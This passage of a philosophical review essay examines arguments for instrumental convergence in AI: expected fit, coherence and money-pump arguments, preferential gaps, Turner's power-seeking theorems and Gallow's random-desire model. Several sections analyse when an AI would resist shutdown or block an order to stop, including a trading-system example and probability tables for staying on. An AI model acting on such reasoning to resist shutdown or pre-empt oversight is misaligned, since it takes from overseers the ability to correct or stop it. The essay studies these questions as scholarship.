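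Their solution is to combine the two ideas in *expected fit*. They give each outcome a number F from 0, if it completely frustrates the goal, to 1, if it completely satisfies it, and then average these numbers by probability:

EF(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × F(outcome)

Doing A rather than B promotes the goal if A has the higher expected fit with it, and the degree of promotion is the size of the difference. Annie should keep her 49 bars unless having 49 fits her goal less than a hundredth as well as having 100 would.

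Sharadin holds that the objections to the contrastive probability account apply equally to a contrastive account in terms of expected fit. They do in the gum case, but not in the sand case. Suppose the beach is so large that no agent could ever finish the count. With moderate resources, the agent will count half the grains. With extreme resources it would count 90% of them, but its attempt to get those resources has only an 80% chance of success, and if it fails, no grains are counted. The probability of a complete count is zero on both plans, so on the probability account neither promotes the goal more than the other. If F is the share of grains counted, the expected fit is 0.50 for the moderate plan and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for the extreme one. Using expected fit instead of probability therefore changes the result in Bostrom's favour.

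### When the agent compares all its options

Other writers have mostly cited Sharadin's argument without answering it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists it among the published criticisms of convergence, and Tarsney, after introducing Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms, mentions Sharadin in a footnote as a more general sceptic. But Tarsney's assumption that agents maximize expected utility suggests a reply. Such an agent scores every option open to it and takes the best. It compares the options with each other, so it doesn't need a separate baseline for judging whether an act promotes its goal.

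Suppose an agent can gather no resources, moderate resources or extreme resources before it starts work. The table gives its chance of achieving each of three goals, after accounting for the time and risk of gathering.

| Goal | Gather none | Gather moderate | Gather extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy gum today | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Buy gum at some point | 0 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Put a telescope into orbit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

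The agent can pick the highest number in each row without a theory of promotion. If a goal can only succeed or fail, the agent needs only to prefer the plan most likely to achieve it, which doesn't require the full theory of expected utility. This answers the complaint that Bostrom's argument is incomplete without an account of promotion, but only by assuming something about how the agent chooses.

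It doesn't rescue the second premise, however. Extreme resources beat none in every row, but this never affects the agent's choice, because moderate resources always beat none too. The choice depends on whether extreme resources beat moderate ones, and in the first row they don't. Sharadin's main point therefore holds without the contrastive theory, because an agent that compares all its options compares extreme resources with moderate ones, and the result depends on its goal.

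The second row shows that the gum example depends on whether *having* a dollar makes it certain that you will get your gum. Having a million could improve your chances if the shop might be shut, since a millionaire could pay the owner to open it, but it could not if the dollar already guaranteed success. Tarsney's results show that a maximizer never rates a position lower because it offers more options. To guarantee that it rates the position strictly higher whatever its goal, the new options must let it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. That is impossible for an agent whose success is already certain, but it may be possible for one with a 99% chance. Sharadin's example works mainly because of the phrase "right now", since nobody can acquire a million dollars on the way to the corner store. Without the deadline, an agent that cared only about the gum would go after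 the million for an extra half a percentage point, as long as the attempt was safe enough.

Sharadin's general answer to replies of this kind is that they tacitly assume something about what the agent wants, when Bostrom's argument was supposed to work for almost any goal. In the case of near-certainty, this answer is partly fair. A maximizer prefers a 99.5% chance to a 99% chance because of its decision rule, which applies to every goal, so the goal itself need not include a wish for near-certainty. But the agent will act on such a small gain only if it has no deadline and wants nothing else that the search for resources would damage by more than the gain is worth, and these are assumptions about its goals. If it also cared slightly about leaving the shopkeeper in peace, half a percentage point might not be enough to make it act.

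### Goals that are never finished

Bostrom's examples mostly avoid the problem of the gum, because they involve goals that an agent can always pursue further. A machine that calculates the digits of pi can always build another data centre. Sharadin calls such goals open-ended and makes two replies.

Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general. Even if extreme resources promote every open-ended goal, he would still have to show that most of the goals these agents might have are open-ended. Sharadin sees no reason to believe this, citing Gallow's work on randomly chosen desires. This is a good objection to an argument that starts from complete ignorance of the machine's goals. It has less force against someone who is making a forecast about real systems and has evidence that their developers will give them open-ended tasks. But that argument no longer starts from ignorance,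 and much of its support has to come from the evidence about tasks.

Sharadin's other reply applies the distinction between usefulness and pursuit to open-ended goals. Having extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones, but seeking extreme resources is harder, and failure may be more devastating.

Whether this deters the machine depends on how much it values further progress. Suppose it is sure to calculate one trillion digits with moderate resources. With extreme resources it could calculate 100 trillion, but the attempt to get them works only 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it with no digits. If its utility is proportional to the number of digits, the attempt is worth five trillion digits on average, and a maximizer will take the gamble. It would decline only if the chance of success were below 1%. If the machine instead values 100 trillion digits only twice as much as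 one trillion, it will refuse unless the attempt works more than half the time. The goal is open-ended in both cases, since the machine always prefers more digits. So Sharadin is right that the usefulness of extreme resources doesn't settle the matter, but an open-ended goal can make even a very risky attempt worthwhile.

Sharadin suggests that the same argument applies to other dangerous behaviour, such as seeking extreme power or influence. Power and influence also come in degrees, so we can always ask why a moderate amount wouldn't do. The argument is harder to extend to survival. When an operator is about to switch a machine off for good, the machine may only be able to allow it or prevent it. Preventing it *rather than* allowing it will then promote most goals that still need the machine's work, and machines are likely to face this choice. But the machine may also have milder options,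 such as asking for ten more minutes or handing the project to another system. Unless force would serve its goal better than asking, it then has no reason to resist by force rather than ask.

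## Whether avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility

An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility doesn't need a theory of promotion, but so far we have only assumed that advanced AI systems would choose this way. Omohundro and Yudkowsky tried to derive this from the weaker assumption that a capable agent doesn't give up things it wants for nothing. They argued that an agent will do so in some situations unless its choices fit a utility function, so the choices of AI systems should come to fit one as the systems become more capable. Philosophers call this a coherence argument. If it works, we can predict how machines will choose without a theory of how they ought to choose, because it relies only on competence, which developers are already trying to produce.

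### Four conditions on preferences

The utility function comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theorem about an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. An agent's preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

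| Axiom | In plain words | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them | Having no preference between two careers, and still having none when one of them offers slightly more pay |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
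| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else in the two lotteries is the same | Changing one's mind about A and B because a coin flip might cancel the whole choice |
| Continuity | If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B to gamble on A if the risk of C is small enough, and keep B if the risk is large enough | Refusing to accept any risk of death, however small, for any benefit |

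An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it gave each outcome a number and maximized the probability-weighted average, though it needn't represent those numbers or calculate with them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which examines the coherence argument in detail, Bales (2023) adopts this reading because it is enough to predict what a system will do.

The theorem is not about losses, so a critic can accept it and still deny that machines will satisfy the axioms. Defenders of the coherence argument have to show that violating an axiom leads to losses. They usually do this with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off.

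### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and would pay a penny to act on any of these preferences. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tells this story with one fee for the whole circle. If the seller charges for every swap, it goes like this:

1. The customer has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple.
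2. She pays a penny to swap the pineapple for onion.
3. She pays a penny to swap the onion for mushroom.

She is back where she started with three cents less, and her preferences lead her to go round again. If she started with $10, she would make a thousand swaps and end up with a slice of pineapple pizza and no money, when she could have had the pineapple and $9.99 by stopping after the first swap.

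Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have protected her, and the argument doesn't support one ranking over another. It shows only that her strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect she cared about and worse in none. Omohundro made the same point about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis between them.

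An agent can waste resources in this way even when no one is exploiting it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If the administrator pays for the transplant and skips the other two, he saves one life when he could have saved 103 for $110,000. Apart from complications with large, indivisible purchases, he can avoid such mistakes only if his spending is consistent with a single price per life, though he may never think about that price and may find the idea offensive.

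A more surprising pump works on people who break the independence axiom, as many do in a well-known pair of choices:

| Choice | Option A | Option B | What most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | A 90% chance of $5 million | A |
| Second | A 50% chance of $1 million | A 45% chance of $5 million | B |

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of $1 million be 1, and that of $5 million be *x*. Preferring A in the first choice requires 1 > 0.9*x*, so *x* must be less than 10/9. Preferring B in the second requires 0.45*x* > 0.5, so *x* must be greater than 10/9, and therefore no utility function is consistent with both preferences.

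To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky introduces a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets the first choice's option A or option B, depending on the switch, which starts at A. Before the flip, she is in effect facing the second choice, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, she is facing the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back, so she has spent two cents to leave it where it started. If the coin lands heads, she wins nothing and has lost a penny.

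These stories are persuasive but not proofs. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls them "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and relies on published theorems for the rigorous argument.

### Whether every axiom has a money pump

Bales divides the coherence argument into three premises: an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a money pump, advanced AI systems won't be open to money pumps, and knowing that these systems behave like expected utility maximizers would help us predict what they will do. He rejects all three as stated but thinks a weaker version of each is worth keeping.

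Bales thinks the clearest problem with the first premise is continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Consider an agent that won't accept any risk of a certain disaster. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. This is odd, but the agent gets a little extra safety for each penny, so it isn't certain to lose. Bales thinks an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might be like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. A stranger might try to exploit such a system by promising it infinite benefits for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could do more with the £100 elsewhere.

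Bales suggests that we could drop continuity and use a more permissive model, or keep it while remembering that it is a simplifying assumption. Neither choice seems to undermine the convergence thesis, because an agent that will give up the same amount for smaller and smaller reductions in the risk of failure has, if anything, more use for resources than an ordinary maximizer.

Recent work also questions the converse, that satisfying the axioms protects agents from dominated choices. It concerns Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Savage requires probabilities to add up only over finite collections of states, so there can be infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that each have probability zero even though one of them is certain to occur. Suppose we improve an act by adding 1/*n* utility in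 each state *n*. The improved act is better in every state. But the first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and the gain in every other state is less than 1/1000, so the expected gain is less than 1/1000. The same argument works for any finite number of states, so the expected gain is zero and the maximizer is indifferent between the two acts.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) proves that, with countably many states, every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has blind spots of this kind. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) reaches a similar result when outcomes can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The blind spots disappear if we also require probabilities to add up over infinite collections and restrict which sets of states count as events, so they are unlikely to affect a real machine. But they undermine the idea that satisfying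 Savage's axioms is the same as avoiding dominated choices.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

A more serious objection concerns completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the results that AI safety writers had cited for the claim that only expected utility maximizers can avoid dominated strategies, and found that none of them establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms, without mentioning dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro's 2007 derivation overlooked completeness.

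Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, so completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered two things has to take one. We can tell the two cases apart by improving one of the options slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer the first pot once it contains $11. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

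Thornley attributes a money pump for such agents to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A and knows in advance which swaps it will be offered.

| Step | What the agent can do | An agent that chooses arbitrarily | An agent that remembers |
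|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | Keep A, or swap it for B | May swap | May swap |
| Second offer | Keep B, or swap it for A-minus | May swap | Keeps B |
| Possible result | | A-minus, when it could have had A | B, which it doesn't rank below A |

The agent in the last column has a policy of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It gave up A, so it won't accept A-minus. Refusing A-minus doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A-minus to B.

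Thornley shows that this works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between C and D. If it likes C less than A, it must take D under the policy. This would be a problem only if it liked D less than C. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that predicted this would have kept A. So the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, and no money pump for completeness can exploit it.

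Such an agent is not an expected utility maximizer over eggs and albums. It may take the album over the egg with a dollar. On another day, when it hasn't turned anything down, it may take the plain egg over the album. A complete and transitive ranking that allowed both choices would have to put the plain egg at least as high as the egg with a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with a dollar. Its choice between the album and the plain egg can also depend on what it gave up earlier, which Tarsney's model of instrumental rationality rules out.

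Gaps in an agent's preferences could also change which instrumental goals it has. Suppose that A is finishing a project with extra computing power, A-minus is finishing it without the extra power, and B is being switched off. The agent prefers A to A-minus, so it has a reason to acquire computing power if it is going to finish. But it doesn't prefer finishing to being switched off, so its preferences give it no reason to resist shutdown. It therefore has the usual instrumental goal of acquiring resources but not the usual goal of self-preservation.

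In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which both Thornley and Bales discuss, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four axioms. (By Bales's account, Gustafsson's argument for continuity is the one about paying a penny, which involves no certain loss.) To show that rationality requires completeness, it may be enough that nothing in the agent's preferences stops it from making both swaps. Predicting that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences requires more than that, because a system with gaps in its preferences could adopt the policy. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent that lacks it.

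Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticized coherence arguments himself, replied in the comments on Thornley's post with a short theorem of his own. If an agent always has a price for moving from one state of the world to another, and nobody can profit by leading it in a circle, then its preferences don't form cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls far short of deriving a utility function. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he thought the sense was strange, because any summary of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some assumptions. They still disagreed, mostly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake, but they agreed that the mathematics doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences.

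Bales wants to model how a system behaves, not how it makes decisions, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for that purpose, though he doesn't develop the point. An observer who saw only the two swaps could describe the cautious agent as liking the album best. But to cover its choices on other days too, the observer would have to let the ranking depend on what the agent had turned down before, and with that much freedom, almost any behaviour will fit some ranking.

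Thornley's agent is therefore enough to show that the derivation fails, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce or remove preferential gaps in AI systems.

### The price of perfect consistency

The second premise, that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, rests on the effort to make them competent. Developers improve the systems, weaker ones drop out of use, and AI helps design later ones. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these processes should remove that weakness.

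Bales agrees that it will remove some of it, but he doubts that it will remove all of it, and points to successful organizations that have never done so. Suppose a company's board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A majority of the board prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular, like the pizza customer's. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

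An exploitable preference does harm only if another party knows about it, wants to take advantage of it, and has the right things to trade. Bales adds that consistent preferences offer little protection against a determined enemy, who can use lies, threats or better information about the stock market.

The hospital administrator example partly answers this objection, because he wastes lives even though no one is exploiting him. Bales concedes in a footnote that ordinary events can lead an inconsistent agent through a bad series of choices. He thinks this supports protecting against such losses only in situations that actually arise. That seems correct, but those are the situations in which people most want to predict what an agent will do. A system that handles money or energy all day will gain from using them consistently, even if it is still inconsistent about choices it never faces.

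Consistency also has drawbacks. The effort it takes could instead make the system better at something else. Because exact maximization takes too much computation, a real system has to approximate it or use a cruder picture of the world. And a system with circular preferences may prefer not to have a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with a consistent ranking must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C instead. It will then give up resources to get A rather than C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

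Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that we may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than we are, so it may make sense to treat it as coherent anyway. This is a reason to doubt that we could find its errors, but it doesn't tell us which utility function to use when we predict its behaviour.

In the version of the premise that Bales keeps, the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximizers, especially in common situations and in those where people are likely to exploit them. How far it will push them is an open question.

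### How any behaviour can maximize utility

Even an exact maximizer may be unpredictable unless we know something about its utility function. The pizza customer looks inconsistent only because we assume that she cares about toppings and money. If she instead wanted pineapple at 12:01, onion at 12:02 and mushroom at 12:03, and was happy to pay for the changes, then she got exactly what she wanted. Bales makes the same point with someone who trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time.

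Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a method for describing any behaviour as utility maximization. For a robot that only twitches, the utility function looks at the entire history of the world up to each moment and assigns 1 if the robot does what its program makes it do after that history, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximizes this function. The same method works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter "A".

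Suppose somebody is about to unplug the twitching robot, whose program tells it to keep twitching. We can assign utility 1 to every complete history in which the robot follows its program throughout, and 0 to the rest. The robot then gets 1 if it twitches until its power runs out and 0 if it stops to guard the plug, so it maximizes expected utility by doing nothing to save itself. If this utility function is allowed, maximizing expected utility is compatible with any behavior, and we can't infer from it that the robot will protect itself or gather resources.

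The axioms constrain behaviour more if we assume that the agent cares only about snapshots of the world, such as which pizza it has and how much money is left, and not about how it got there. Shah doesn't think we are entitled to assume this, and it is certainly false of people. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo 2019) examines the dispute in more detail and concludes that Shah was broadly right, though the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested.

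Shah agrees with the objection that nobody would build a twitching superintelligence, but this is a claim about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from coherence. He also observes that Omohundro starts with systems that already have goals and argues from there to a utility function, so the coherence argument can't show that a machine will have goals in the first place.

### Pressure from inside the agent

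Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks this objection proves less than people have assumed. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, but to forecast how machines will behave, we need to know what coherence makes more probable. Coherence can be good evidence about behaviour even if it doesn't rule any behaviour out.

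She also denies that an agent is coherent merely because an observer can invent a utility function for it. What matters is whether its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user:

1. It agrees to a basic membership for $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7.
3. It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings.

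The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the assistant internally has separate preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting its user's money by its own standards. If it can notice this, it has a reason to change, and anyone able to modify it has a reason to do so.

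It may be unclear what an internal preference is if it isn't just a pattern in behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. From outside, the cars are doing the same thing, but the second is more likely to drive off soon because only the couple in that car has a conflict to resolve.

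She expects agents that resolve such conflicts to become more consistent versions of themselves. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for an intricate sequence of purchases. It then stops undoing its own work and pursues the same things more effectively. Such a process would rarely turn an ordinary agent into one that cares only about twitching.

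This is a convincing answer to the claim that we can learn nothing from coherence, but it applies only to agents that already have something like preferences about outcomes. Grace acknowledges this and doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She notes that people still give inconsistent answers to the two choices about millions of dollars, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) takes a similar position. It accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

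Training may lead a system to care about results, which coherence alone can't do. A developer who rewards a system for finishing tasks will penalize it for going in circles, and the system will earn nothing extra by caring about the exact history of its own movements. We can therefore expect training to favour systems that act as if they care about results. But this evidence comes from how developers train the systems, and it doesn't settle whether a system will care about results beyond its tasks, or about anything besides results.

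Bales draws a similar lesson from the failure of the third premise. To get predictions from expected utility theory, we have to restrict which utility functions an AI system might have, and we need evidence for the restriction. That evidence might come from studying the descendants of current training methods, or from an argument that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones. He notes that convergence would be plausible for a system with a utility function broad in scope, such as one that gave a point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. But he suggests that if we already knew this much about a system's goals, that knowledge might be more useful than the formal model.

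A system can also be competitive without caring only about results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's own actions as well as the state of the world, and that preferences about actions can make an agent safer. The post uses the example of finance. Suppose a trading system gains 10 units of utility from another day of trading, but loses 100 if it trades after being ordered to stop. Once the order arrives, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so the system stops. It is still a coherent maximizer, and nobody can money-pump it.

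The details of the penalty matter, however. If the system could block the order to stop before anyone sent it, it could earn its 10 units without ever trading after such an order. An expected utility maximizer with this utility function would prefer to block the order, unless its designers had penalized that too.

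## What follows if agents do maximize expected utility

Even if advanced AI systems do maximize expected utility, with no gaps or cycles in their preferences, we wouldn't know what they want. To find out how much convergence follows from their rationality, we would have to survey the goals they might have and see how often those goals lead to the same choice.

The simplest way to survey an agent's possible preferences is to count them. An agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to outcome *a*, or stay on and then choose between outcomes *b* and *c*. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties.

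| Best outcome | Rankings, best first | What a maximizer does |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a b c*, *a c b* | Lets itself be switched off |
| *b* | *b a c*, *b c a* | Stays on and chooses *b* |
| *c* | *c a b*, *c b a* | Stays on and chooses *c* |

If the six rankings are equally likely, the agent stays on in two thirds of cases, even if it doesn't value being on for its own sake. If staying on gave it nine outcomes to choose from instead of two, it would stay on in nine tenths of cases.

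The theory of rational choice supplies only the last column of the table. The count also needs an assumption about goals, that all the rankings are equally likely, and an assumption about the situation, that shutdown leads to one outcome while staying on leads to two. The mathematical work on instrumental convergence makes this count much more general, but it still depends on assumptions of both kinds.

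### Counting relabelled rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned the count into a set of theorems. Rohin Shah, the critic of coherence arguments, was a coauthor. The theorems use the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, each action moves it to a new state, and each state gives the agent a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ for each step it has to wait, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

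Such an agent maximizes expected utility, but Tarsney points out that the model already restricts its final goals, because the agent must care about a discounted sum of separate rewards. An agent that wanted its life to form a good story, for example, might not fit the model.

To compare policies without knowing the rewards, Turner and colleagues record how often each policy visits each state, and they discount later visits in the same way as later rewards. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent starts in state *s*, moves to *b* and stays there forever. It makes one visit to *s* and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to *b*, so the value of its policy is

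1 × R(*s*) + 9 × R(*b*)

where R is the reward in each state. If it settles in *c*, the last term becomes 9 × R(*c*), and if it lets itself be switched off, 9 × R(*a*). We can therefore think of the agent's options as the lists of discounted visits it can bring about. Shutdown allows one list. Staying on allows a copy of that list, with *b* in place of *a*, and another list besides. This is the sense in which staying on gives the agent more options.

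The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. A reward function assigns rewards to states, and rearranging the same rewards among the states gives other reward functions. Staying on is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favour staying on as strictly favour shutdown.

| Rewards to hand out | Different versions | Favour shutdown | Favour staying on | Tie |
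|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown strictly best with one that makes staying on strictly best, by swapping the rewards of *a* and *b*. Different functions have different partners, so the versions that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. The same argument works in much larger environments, as long as what the agent can do after one action contains a relabelled copy of what it can do after the other.

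Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over reward functions. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. They prove that states with more options tend to have more power in this sense.

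Optimal agents don't always seek power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go north, to a position from which it can reach three final states, or north-east, to a position from which it can reach only two of those three but reaches them sooner. The northern position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the agent should go north only if the third state is the best one, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it should go north-east, because that gets it to the best state sooner. The distinction between usefulness and pursuit therefore applies even in a model where every agent is perfectly rational.

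Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so the main theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. Only where they can end up matters to these agents, and they tend not to end up in any particular state if they could settle elsewhere. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room probably won't idle forever on one given spot, though it may well pass over it. But it can't pass through shutdown, because it never leaves that state, so most reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown entirely. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a living player has thousands of other possible futures. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour not dying at once, even though very few of them resemble the real score.

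Patience makes a large difference. If γ is zero, the agent looks only at the next state, and later options don't affect its choice. If rewards are also drawn in the same way for every state, the agent is no more likely to move towards many options than towards few. Expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to be patient, so the theorem for average rewards relies on an assumption about goals.

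Turner and colleagues state other limits themselves. Their results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. (The extension to other decision rules came later, from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.)

### Desires drawn at random

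Gallow also assumes a perfect maximizer but allows it to care about anything. A "world" in this model is a complete way for things to turn out, and the agent's desires assign each world a number. We know nothing about these desires, so we treat them as random draws that meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected number. Each world's number is as likely to be a given distance above that expected number as below it. Knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another.

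The worlds are detailed enough to include what the agent did. If the agent takes a break from calculating pi to dismantle humanity, it ends up in a different world from any it could have reached by continuing to calculate. It may prefer either outcome. Gallow thinks this is the right way to model real decisions, because we shouldn't assume that the agent has no objection to the break.

On these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so there is no convergence in a choice between two single acts. But it doesn't follow that three or more acts are equally likely to be *best*.

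Suppose act A leads to one known world, while B and C are each a coin flip between two worlds of their own. The expected utility of B is an average of two random numbers, and averages vary less than single draws. A is therefore more likely than B or C to be either the best act or the worst. If the draws come from a normal distribution, A is best about 37% of the time and B and C about 32% each. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance with the quantity

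‖P‖ = √(Σ P(world, given the act)²)

which is 1 for A and about 0.71 for B and C, and proves that an act becomes more likely to be best as this number rises.

Perfect rationality produces a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow doubts that this supports Bostrom's argument. The results of a new technology or of greater intelligence are hard to foresee, so the bias may count against pursuing either. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may also leave more to chance than its destruction.

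A second bias favours acts that allow more choices later. A game might offer a different prize on each of ten days and end as soon as the agent takes one. Nine of the ten plans pass up the first day's prize, so an agent with randomly drawn desires will wait nine times out of ten. Gallow's bias towards preserving desires works in much the same way, since only an agent that keeps its desires can still choose by them later.

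But a bias towards more choices need not favour survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, most of the agent's plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

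An act favoured by a bias may be improbable. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. There is no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such, and the biases that do exist at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

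### Single plans and first moves

Gallow asked for comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of the same paper, and one reader argued that we should ask how likely the agent is to *begin* by improving its technology, rather than compare single plans. Any one plan that begins this way might be no better than any one plan that doesn't, yet nearly all the best plans might begin this way. In the opening example, shutdown and "stay on, then choose *b*" are equally likely to be best, but the agent stays on in two thirds of cases because two of the three plans involve staying on.

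Gallow said earlier in the exchange that two opposing biases are at work when plans involve seeking power. More plans start by gaining power, but those plans leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the case the reader described. We can say a little more about shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one known world, and the agent has two plans for staying on, each of which might lead to any of several equally likely worlds.

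| Worlds each plan might lead to | Chance that the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 52% |

Uncertainty weakens the bias towards staying on but can't reverse it. By Gallow's result, each plan for staying on has an even chance of beating shutdown, and adding a second plan can't lower the chance that at least one does. More plans would strengthen the bias. With a hundred independent plans of the most uncertain kind, the agent would stay on about 60% of the time. So if shutdown is a single option and staying on offers several, an agent that can stick to its plans is more likely than not to avoid shutdown. This supports the view that survival is convergent to some degree, but it is much weaker than the claim that almost any agent will resist shutdown.

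The same reader proposed a model in which better technology lets an agent make larger changes to the world without increasing the number of actions it can take. Whether this creates a bias towards technology depends on how we draw the agent's desires. Suppose the agent may use only one of two tools. The weak tool can make a lamp 1% brighter or 1% dimmer, and the strong tool can double its brightness or turn it off. If we draw the agent's desires for the four results independently, each tool is best half the time. But if the agent values the two tiny changes equally, as most agents surely would, we draw only three values, and the strong tool is best two thirds of the time.

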